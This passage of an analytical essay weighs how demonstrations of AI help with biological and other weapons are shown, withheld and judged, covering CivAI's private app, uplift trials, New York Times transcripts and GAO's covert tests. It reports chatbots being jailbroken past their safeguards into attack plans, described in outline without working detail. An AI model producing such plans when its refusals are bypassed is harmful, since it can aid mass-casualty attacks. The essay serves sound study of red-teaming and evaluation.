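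The computer was probably genuine. A US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used it, according to the Taipei Times (2002). The memo's authorship is a little less certain, and Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* described it as "apparently written" by al-Zawahiri. If al-Zawahiri did write it, a senior leader told a colleague in private that public warnings had made a difference, and he remembered from them how easy the weapon would be to make, which a demonstration is also likely to stress.

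The memo cannot prove that al-Qaeda would have ignored these weapons without the warnings. Bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, the year before the memo, and al-Qaeda had included a committee for such weapons when it formalised its organisation in the early 1990s. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work on them to a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought that the group became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. These accounts are compatible, because a group that already wanted weapons of mass destruction might still have needed somebody to point out a particular kind.

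One public warning that may have influenced al-Qaeda came from William Cohen, the US secretary of defense, on television in November 1997. He held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. A photograph of him with the bag was allegedly found later in Afghanistan. The link is only a possibility, but Cohen's appearance was a kind of public demonstration, and it contained no technical information, so redaction could not have reduced any effect it had on al-Qaeda. Redaction protects against data hazards but does much less to limit the attention a demonstration draws to a weapon.

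The warnings also seem to have exaggerated how easy the weapon was to make. Al-Qaeda started its programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist it first relied on failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when the invasion began. Drawing attention to the weapon was enough to start the programme, or at least encourage it, but not to make it succeed.

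Lewis and colleagues write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's programme, which is a stronger claim than the memo supports. They also give the older example of Japan, which took countries' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers considered them useful, and began its own programme. Al-Qaeda and Japan both had staff and a military purpose, so we can infer little from them about how a lone nihilist of the kind Hansen fears would respond to an app.

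### The unilateralist's curse

A group may weigh these hazards carefully and still misjudge them. Several groups may also be making the same decision at once, and they do not all reach the same conclusion. In December 2025, for example, RAND openly published a report that considers past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses, while CivAI was showing its own virus material only in private.

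Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any member of a group can act alone, the group will act more often than it should, even if every member is unbiased and wants what is best for the public. Members' judgements still vary, and the person most optimistic about an action will be the one who takes it.

Suppose publishing a certain demonstration would be a mistake, and ten groups could each publish it. Each group independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 percent.

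If each of N groups independently has a probability p of erring, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows how this risk grows with N and how small p must be to keep it at 10 percent.

| Groups able to publish | Chance that at least one publishes, if each errs 10% of the time | Error rate per group that would keep the overall chance at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
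| 2 | 19% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.5% |

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows where such an error rate might come from. In its model, an action has a true value, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each agent estimates that value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16 percent chance of acting wrongly. With four such agents, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50 percent.

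The agents can reduce the danger by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. If the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, two agents do best if each acts only when its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and four agents do best with a threshold of about 1. A group deciding alone whether to publish a demonstration should likewise want the benefits to look clearly larger than the harm, and should ask why others with similar material have not published it. Those others may have seen a danger that the group missed, or they may have lacked the time or interest.

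Talking to the other groups would help, but sharing a hazardous protocol exposes it to more people. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that groups could instead follow a rule about who decides. In their model, even an arbitrary rule works, such as letting the tallest person decide, because only one person then has the chance to make a mistake. The outside biologists CivAI consulted checked whether the steps were correct, which is a separate question from whether to publish them.

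Publication is less likely if the groups tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten follow the advice of one virologist who is wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance of publication falls from 65 percent to 10 percent. If they follow a shared adviser half the time and judge independently the other half, it is about 38 percent. But when the shared adviser is wrong, all ten groups publish and none is left to object. Each group also learns less from the others' restraint, since nine groups that asked the same virologist are relying on one opinion. Groups concerned with AI and biology probably read much of the same research and know many of the same experts, so their mistakes are likely to be partly shared.

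The formula assumes that publication would be a mistake, so it cannot settle whether it would be. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but points out that institutions often control the curse. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. A public demonstration of AI-assisted biology plausibly falls under all three. Checks on DNA orders might still stop someone from using a published protocol, but no later stage would stop the publication itself.

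*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses historical examples to argue the opposite. It quotes an admission in the 2016 paper that universal conformity might not have done more good than harm, because progress often came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Its own examples include Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. But it exempts weapons technology as an area where caution is warranted, so it offers little support for publishing a virus protocol. It is more useful as an argument against treating every lone decision as suspect. One commenter recommends thinking independently but acting together, which would let a group argue publicly that others are too cautious without releasing the disputed material.

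### The costs of privacy

Keeping a demonstration private can draw attackers' attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. CivAI's app is private but well publicised, and an attacker who reads about it learns that some people in Washington found its contents frightening.

A more practical objection is that privacy protects weak claims from scrutiny. In 2013 scientists announced what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from bad actors, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. According to Lewis and colleagues, when other laboratories received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence was well meant,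 but it limited the number of people who could discover the error or work on a treatment. A private demonstration also limits who can find errors, and a presenter with poor evidence can justify withholding it by saying it is too dangerous to share.

Privacy also favours people with access, because the presenter decides which officials and reporters see the material. A sceptical virologist at a small university may never get an invitation. There is no evidence that CivAI avoids critics, but its audience has no easy way to know. A commentary on the toxin case, quoted by Lewis and colleagues, called it unethical to hold back research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. A group whose influence depends on exclusive briefings has such a motive, even if it is also sincerely worried about misuse.

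The remaining objection to keeping demonstrations private is that the public has a stake in the decision. In the late 1970s, the staff of the Progressive magazine worked out and published how the hydrogen bomb works, because they believed secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without proper scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps still too soon to say whether the magazine had been wrong. CivAI writes that policymakers, educators and the public must "collectively decide" how to govern AI, but at present only officials see the demonstration that gives instructions for a virus. The public is shown one that gives advice on hiding an affair.

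The magazine's complaint was more convincing than its remedy. Voters can take part in decisions about nuclear weapons without knowing how to build one, and they can take part in decisions about AI without knowing how to make a virus. They would benefit from knowing how often a chatbot complied, how many attempts it took, what the outside experts found wrong, and how the answers compared with an ordinary search. CivAI could publish much of that without giving anyone access to the app.

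## What can a non-expert learn from watching one?

A non-expert who watches CivAI's pathogen app can see that a chatbot answers a request it was supposed to refuse, but will find it much harder to tell whether the answer would help anyone make a weapon. TIME's account includes statements on that second question from the reporter, CivAI, Google and Anthropic. Each is about something different, so all four could be true even though they seem to disagree.

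### The dispute over CivAI's instructions

TIME's reporter could not tell whether the recipes would work. The reporter would have had to say the same whether the protocol was accurate or garbled, so the admission is evidence only of how much the reporter could judge.

CivAI's statement that independent experts had found the steps "by and large correct" is more informative. If the experts were right, the models were not producing plausible nonsense. But TIME does not say who the experts were, how many CivAI asked, or which steps they thought were wrong.

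The wrong steps matter because one of them can ruin the whole protocol. Suppose a protocol has 13 steps, like the one CivAI showed to Gross, and each step independently has a 95 percent chance of being right. All 13 will then be right only about half the time. At 80 percent per step, "by and large correct" is still a fair description, but all 13 will be right only about 5 percent of the time. A trained virologist might repair a bad step, but a novice probably wouldn't know which one to repair.

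Google replied that it could not verify research it had not seen, which is not evidence that the instructions were wrong. The company's spokesperson did describe a sensible check, in which a specialist assesses both the prompts and the responses. The prompts matter because a presenter who knows some biology can put part of the answer into the question. Google could presumably have tried similar requests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, though TIME does not report that it did.

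Anthropic's trials had put Claude 3.5 Sonnet below the company's threshold for danger. TIME does not describe their design, but Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) outlines an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. If the trials of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were similar, they showed that the model improved people's plans by less than Anthropic's threshold, but it may still have given some help, and its steps may have been correct.

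They also provide no information about Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other model in the app. The Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for Google DeepMind or the five other developers it compared with Anthropic.

RAND's researchers reached a view close to CivAI's. They held conversations with three models from 2024, including an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate instructions. This is compatible with Anthropic's result if accurate instructions helped a novice little more than the internet would have. RAND instead concluded that flawed safety assessments may be creating a false sense of security. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to measure what novices achieve with and without the model.

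### Why a convincing transcript is weak evidence

A lay viewer who reads a transcript of an AI system's response cannot spot the errors in it, and does not see what a search engine would have produced in the same hour or watch anyone try the steps in a laboratory. So the viewer would probably be just as impressed if the system gave no uplift.

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much this matters. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, 200 of which would give a novice real uplift. Before seeing any evidence, a viewer should put the chance that a randomly picked system would give real uplift at 20 percent.

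Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems provide real uplift, so a viewer starts out 20 percent confident that any given system does. Suppose also that a system with uplift produces a convincing transcript 95 percent of the time, and a system without it does so 70 percent of the time. The second figure is high because chatbots write fluently about most subjects, including ones on which they are wrong or unhelpful. On these numbers, 190 systems with uplift and 560 without it produce convincing transcripts. About 25 percent of the convincing transcripts therefore come from systems with uplift, so seeing one should raise the viewer's confidence from 20 percent to about 25 percent.

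In general, the probability that uplift is real, given the evidence, is p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b), where p is the probability before seeing the evidence, a is the chance of seeing it if uplift is real, and b is the chance of seeing it if uplift is not real. The table shows the results for two better kinds of evidence, again with invented numbers.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if uplift is real | Chance of seeing it if not | Belief afterwards, starting from 20% |
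|---|---|---|---|
| A transcript that convinces a lay viewer | 95% | 70% | About 25% |
| A favourable review by an expert | 90% | 30% | About 43% |
| A controlled trial that finds uplift | 80% | 5% | 80% |

Each row starts from the same 20 percent. Multiplying the rows together would be a mistake, because an expert who reviews a transcript judges the same text that impressed the lay viewer.

The trial is the most persuasive because it rarely finds uplift where there is none, even though it is slightly less likely than the transcript to detect real uplift. Evidence of uplift is strong when it is much more likely to appear if the uplift is real than if it isn't, and a transcript that suggests uplift is nearly as likely in either case. An expert can learn more from the transcript by catching errors, but even correct instructions may add nothing to what a novice could find online.

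The transcript's 25 percent is also too high if the presenter made more than one attempt. If the presenter makes two independent attempts and shows the better one, a system without uplift has a 91 percent chance of producing something convincing, and the viewer's belief should rise only to about 21.5 percent. With ten attempts, both kinds of system are almost certain to produce something convincing, so the viewer learns almost nothing about uplift.

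A failed demonstration would be more informative than a successful one. If a chatbot could not produce a convincing transcript in a single attempt, an observer who had put the chance of real uplift at 20 percent should lower it to 4 percent. But a lay audience is unlikely to hear about a failure, because people don't arrange briefings to show officials an unhelpful chatbot.

### Adding a comparison group

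OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports a study of GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone completed five written research tasks covering the stages of making and using a biological weapon. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote the tasks, and the graders did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4.

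On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain both. Only the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may be due to the missing refusals rather than their expertise.

Participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer and more detailed answers. OpenAI warned that this might not mean they knew more, because people who search the internet don't write down everything they find. A lay viewer could easily mistake a chatbot's long answer for a thorough one. OpenAI also noticed from the search histories that detailed protocols, even for quite dangerous agents, were easier to find online than it had expected. A viewer who has never tried such a search may therefore give the chatbot too much credit.

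The most striking results of 2025 came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a written exam that involved no lab work by the AI models. Chow (2025), in *New Lab Partner*, reported a claim that the models now outperformed virologists with doctorates at solving problems in "wet labs", where scientists handle biological material. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The writers chose knowledge that matters in competent laboratory work and is hard to find through a web search. The leading model beat 94 percent of the expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

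A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 48 percent. The test is hard, and another study gives the experts' average as 22 percent, so 48 percent is not the poor mark it would be in most exams. Developers' scores are not always comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one developer's account of its own model, covers only the 107 of 279 questions that have no images. It also cautions that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

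An exam taken by a model alone cannot measure uplift, because uplift depends on what a person does with the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore gave such exams to novices. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds worked through written and multiple-choice questions for two months, alternating between tasks with chatbots and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did longer computer-based tasks, either with chatbots or with only the internet. Most of them did one task each, and some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

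After statistical adjustment, the chatbots raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's summary gives the increase as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the share of right answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 percent without chatbots and 28 percent with them, above the experts' 22 percent. The experts could also use the internet, and had at most half an hour per question.

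In the study, people who said they were completely confident in an answer were right only about 45 percent of the time with chatbots and about 35 percent without. They had worked on the questions and still could not reliably tell when they were wrong, so a lay viewer who watches a demonstration for a few minutes is unlikely to do better.

The other result is that chatbots gave novices no advantage on a long virology task. The novices scored 58 percent without them and 53 percent with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where a chatbot would otherwise have helped. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is shaky. But it suggests that a chatbot's apparent expertise can consist largely of finding the right document.

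Hong and colleagues went further in their laboratory trial by asking novices to do the work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. Of those with chatbots, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used chatbots.

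Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19 percent of novices would succeed with the internet and 40 percent with chatbots. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. The work was far harder for novices than either group expected, and with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, it would have detected the difference only about 36 percent of the time.

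The same kind of calculation as before shows that the failure to find an effect should reassure viewers only a little. Suppose a viewer starts with a 20 percent belief that chatbots double the odds, and the trial has a 36 percent chance of detecting that effect if it exists and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the trial finds nothing, the viewer's belief should fall to about 14 percent.

After the trial had ended, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a slight hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling, so it is evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but does not rule out a worrying one.

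Chatbots seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 percent of people with chatbots succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be difficult because it relies on skills people usually learn from a mentor. The result gives some support to Hiregowdara's claim to TIME that AI is "super helpful" with practical laboratory knowledge. But the internet group also did much better than expected, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

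Between the trial's second and eighth weeks, people using chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. People watching a demonstration are in much the same position as the internet group, because they can imagine the help without finding out where it fails.

### How high scores and failed experiments can both be right

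A model can do very well on the Virology Capabilities Test while its users fail in the laboratory, because for each test question an expert has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and described them in the correct terms. A novice with a failed experiment has to do all this before the chatbot can give a useful answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their result, and add that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

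Some of a model's ability is lost when a novice uses it, even if all the work is on a computer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model working alone scored about 60 percent on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, while novices using chatbots scored 42 percent. Slides prepared for a California State Assembly committee list the models' error rate and users' lack of skill in getting information out of them as likely reasons why misuse has been limited so far. Neither is a permanent barrier, since models make fewer errors over time and people get better at using them.

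Laboratory work also requires more than knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of novices can find out what to do from the internet, that chatbots raise this to 90 percent, and that only one in ten of those who know what to do can carry it out. Overall success then rises from 5 percent to 9 percent. In a trial with 77 people in each group, that would be about four successes against seven, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. An examiner who tested only knowledge would find a dramatic improvement, while the laboratory trial would probably show no statistically significant difference.

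Claude Opus 4 comes close to being a real example. After the tests described in its *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help to novices, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that people in Anthropic's trials wrote notably better plans for acquiring a weapon when they used the company's models. But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4 was one of the available chatbots, overall completion did not improve. Claude may well have helped people write plans without helping them enough to carry out the work.

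### What newer models change

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before that, so most of the work relied on earlier models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst the most advanced systems could do. They also note that novices may become better at using chatbots, and that developers may connect the models to tools that make fewer mistakes with biological data.

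Anthropic's position has changed since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the company already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. The company now focuses on the harder question of whether its models can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. MCNAIR encourages Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to work with outsiders on new tests.

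A company may treat a model as dangerous, as a precaution, before it has proof. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, saying only that it could not rule the danger out. Anthropic's results for more advanced users are mixed. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise planned a catastrophic attack with or without the model. Expert graders found no plan that had both benefited greatly from the model and looked feasible. The model tended to propose complicated approaches over practical ones and was poor at identifying which would work. A lay viewer might well mistake the complicated plan for the more expert one.

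These findings make the age of the models in CivAI's app more important. Someone who watched a demonstration of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2025 saw a model that Anthropic had judged to be below its danger threshold. By then, Anthropic had a newer model that it could not confirm was below the threshold. The demonstration may have made current models seem less knowledgeable than they are, and easier to get answers from.

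### The argument over missing controls and secret evidence

The lack of a comparison group is an old complaint about research on AI and biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked the citations on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some AI models could be too dangerous to release for anyone to download. 1a3orn concluded that none of the citations gave good evidence that such models would add to the danger.

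The essay sets two conditions for a convincing claim. There must be evidence that the AI system provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. A transcript from CivAI's app meets neither condition on its own, because the first requires a comparison with other sources and the second requires some knowledge of what stops people who already have instructions.

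1a3orn's main example is a frequently cited experiment in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named possible pathogens and advised the students on how to obtain them. No group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbots had made any difference. A second study, on a version of Meta's Llama 2, also had no search-engine group. A co-author later accepted that including one would have made the study much more rigorous, but maintained that future models would make pathogens easier to obtain.

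The essay also criticizes Anthropic, which had said its models could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone. The company based this on more than 150 hours of testing by experts but did not publish the data. 1a3orn asked whether the experts had also spent 150 hours trying to find the same information online. Without an answer, readers could not check the claim and had to decide whether to trust Anthropic.

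An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation involved in both of the criticised studies, defended the researchers in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. The employee agreed that the published papers did not show that the models of the time increased risk, but said that scientists in this field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to share. The employee conceded that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach", and should pay trusted critics to examine its case.

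The reply was that security law often rests on evidence the public cannot see. Laws about nuclear secrets and spying, for example, depend partly on what intelligence agencies know. Another commenter objected that governments can invent secret evidence when they need it, citing the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

The defence accurately describes how such laws come about, but it is weaker for a private group like CivAI. An intelligence agency answers to officials who can demand to see its evidence and call in their own specialists, but a congressional office that watches a laptop demonstration usually has nobody in the room who could find a mistake. The Iraq example also shows that official access does not guarantee a sound conclusion.

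Later research has weakened both sides' positions. OpenAI withheld its tasks and marking scheme because they were hazardous, but it published the design, the scores and the comparison with the internet. So researchers can publish evidence of uplift while keeping the protocol secret. 1a3orn had complained that the research could never have found that AI was harmless, but Hong and colleagues ran a trial that could have found a large effect and did not. SecureBio's staff helped run the study by Zhang and colleagues, which included the internet-only comparison that the earlier work lacked and found a large effect on computer-based tasks.

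### What a presenter could add

The most useful addition to a biological demonstration would be a search-engine baseline. Before the briefing, the presenter could ask several people without biological training to attempt the same written task, half using only a search engine and half using the AI system as well. A specialist could then mark the answers without knowing which group wrote them. The audience would need to see only the marks, so nobody would have to hand out more instructions. A test with so few people would not settle the matter, but it would at least provide some evidence about uplift. If this comparison is too expensive, testing one person with a search engine and the same amount of time would still give the audience some idea of what the chatbot added.

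The presenter should also name each model, with its version, its release date and the date of the test. Viewers of CivAI's app could then have learned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet belonged to an older generation and looked up what Anthropic's trials had found. The presenter should say whether the model's safeguards were on and whether the developer's current model gives the same answer. The presenter should report the number of attempts alongside these details, because a success on the first attempt means more than a success on the tenth.

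CivAI already has experts who have read its material, so a written verdict should be the easiest thing for it to add. The experts could sign a statement of what they saw, who chose it, how many steps were wrong, and whether a beginner would have noticed the errors. An official would learn much more from "two of the 13 steps contain an error that would end the attempt" (an invented example) than from "by and large correct", and the specific version is no more dangerous to publish. The experts should also say how much of the answer they could find with an ordinary search, and whether anyone has tested the steps in a laboratory. If nobody has, the audience should hear that before the demonstration.

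## What has been shown to the public, and what was held back?

In 2026 a newspaper and a government audit office each told the public that popular chatbots had helped plan attacks. The newspaper's material was about biological weapons, and the auditors' was about bombs and the electrical grid. Both left out the details an attacker would most want, but they explained more about how outsiders had checked the material than most people giving private briefings have.

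### The New York Times transcripts

Dance's April 2026 article draws on more than a dozen chatbot conversations. The scientists who shared them belong to a small group that AI companies enlist to test products for catastrophic risks. Some of the conversations were with chatbots that anyone could use.

David Relman's test was private because he was examining a chatbot before its release. The chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment, pointed out a security lapse in a large public transit system, and outlined a plan to cause many casualties without getting caught. Relman asked The New York Times to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

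The public is safer not knowing which pathogen was discussed, but withholding the chatbot's name mainly protects the company. Withholding the name may also keep attackers from choosing that product, since Relman thought the safeguards the company added after his test were insufficient. But no company has been held accountable for the conversation, and nobody outside can check whether the changes worked.

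Kevin Esvelt named the chatbots in the conversations he shared with the newspaper. ChatGPT explained how to spread biological material from a weather balloon, Gemini ranked livestock diseases by the economic damage they could do, and Claude gave a recipe for a new toxin to sterilise rodents. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt the toxin to people fairly easily. The article describes these conversations in outline, without the steps. He withheld other chats from the newspaper because he considered them too dangerous to share.

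A third scientist, from the Midwest, withheld his name because he feared professional reprisal. He had asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. The tool produced 8,000 words, which he said were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. The article does not name the virus.

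Readers cannot tell how typical these conversations are. Esvelt has been questioning chatbots since at least 2023 and presumably shared the answers that alarmed him, so the published examples are probably worse than a chatbot's usual answers. But he withheld the worst ones. The article also omits the total number of conversations the scientists held, which would have been safe to print.

The seven outside experts who read the transcripts made the newspaper somewhat less likely to mistake nonsense for something impressive. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed ways to spread infection "remarkably creative and realistic." Jens Kuhn, the bioweapons expert, thought the logistical chats could help skilled biologists develop and refine a plan of attack. Neither remark was about novices, and Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan,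 said he was more concerned about experienced people with AI. He compared a virus to a Swiss watch that an amateur could not take apart and put back together.

The experts' comments therefore fit a narrower claim than the article's. Dozens of experts told the newspaper that AI is among several technologies that have raised the risk by increasing the number of people who could cause harm. The transcripts are better evidence that chatbots might help people who could already cause harm.

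### How the companies replied

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act. She added that Anthropic sets its biology filters strictly and accepts that they will block some harmless questions. OpenAI said the balloon conversation did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to do harm. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies, so neither is disinterested.

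Google said that an earlier version of Gemini had produced Esvelt's chats, and that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions, including the request for the virus protocol. But the article also cites a new report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions. Google's statement is also slightly at odds with the companies' joint position that none of the chats could lead to harm, though the two are compatible if Google blocks such answers as a precaution, since an incomplete protocol might still save an expert some time.

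Esvelt said that Anthropic had changed Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular microbe that threatens agriculture. When the newspaper's journalists asked Claude about the microbe, it refused and suggested continuing with an older version. The older version described in detail the conditions in which the microbe could destroy thousands of acres of an important crop.

Sanderford said the company offered the older model intentionally, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. That makes sense if an older model is too limited to be dangerous, but this one gave a detailed answer, although it is unclear from the article whether anyone checked that answer. A company that announces a fix should at least say whether it applies to every version still available.

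In another test, nearly three years after the White House demonstration, ChatGPT discussed details of the virus from that demonstration after the journalists tried a standard jailbreak. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, likened the models' safeguards to a flimsy wooden fence. The journalists' tests are useful because they show that a layperson could get an answer without a biologist's skill at asking questions, but the journalists were no better placed than other laypeople to tell whether the answer was right.

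### The audit office's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked GAO to examine how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. GAO responded with *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO-27-108814, dated 16 October and released on 18 November. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, explained the work in a video GAO published the same day.

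After talking to experts, the investigators chose two scenarios. In one, an attacker wanted to kill or injure many people with a bomb, and in the other, to harm the economy by attacking the electrical grid. Neither involved biology. They randomly assigned two of the four most used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to each scenario, so each platform had a single test. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

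The investigators posed as ordinary users. Their requests set off safeguards on every platform, but the investigators got past these with common techniques and had a plan from each platform in under 12 hours. Both bomb plans put the device in a vehicle and gave an exact date and time. One named a hotel and the other a convention centre, each in a major city. Both grid plans named particular substations, and one involved a drone while the other involved firearms. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

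The investigators then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had looked at a recipe and confirmed that the device would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). FedScoop reported that other experts said the attack on the grid would have an effect (*Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). For safety, the investigators modified some checks and did not test every instruction.

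They also found mistakes. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that one plan had roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes a third error, an attack date that matched no scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the bomb scenario were "free of hallucinations", but only those two gave exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. He was probably talking about the bomb recipes.

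A bomb recipe suits this kind of check because a bomb squad commander has experience of real devices and can judge a design on paper. A virologist can also say whether the steps of a protocol are correct, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that this check would miss most of what stops a novice. If the auditors had chosen biology, they would have had to accept a much less conclusive verdict or run a long and expensive experiment.

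### What the auditors withheld

The report omits the investigators' prompts and the recipes. It describes common kinds of jailbreak in general terms, without giving the wording that worked. It prints a redacted re-creation of a timeline from one of the bomb plans, and replaces other original material with a modified image and a simulated map. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the chatbot had specified in one bomb plan where to put the vehicle at the convention centre, and GAO cut this detail so that the report could not serve as a blueprint.

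Walsh told Cybernews that the auditors had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish, but that staying quiet would have been like putting one's head in the sand.

GAO's detailed findings identify the platforms only as A, B, C and D, but the report names all four companies' products and states that each produced a plan. A reader knows that ChatGPT failed, for example, and has an even chance of guessing whether it produced a bomb plan or a grid plan. The letters do prevent readers from ranking the platforms, but a ranking would have been a mistake anyway because the platforms faced different tasks.

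GAO's admission that the details "were not novel" may be the most important sentence in its report. GAO wrote that many were available on the internet, but that the platforms had completed in hours what could have taken weeks or months. It added that the platforms could produce ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. This is more modest and more believable than claiming that a chatbot can provide secret information. Kuhn similarly said that the biological transcripts could help people brainstorm.

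But nobody measured the time saved. The investigators did not ask a second team to plan the same attack with a search engine, and "weeks or months" appears to be their own estimate. As professionals, they probably have a reasonable idea of how long such research takes. Without the comparison, though, they can't rule out that a search engine would have produced the plans in two days, which would make the result much less alarming.

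### The objections GAO accepted

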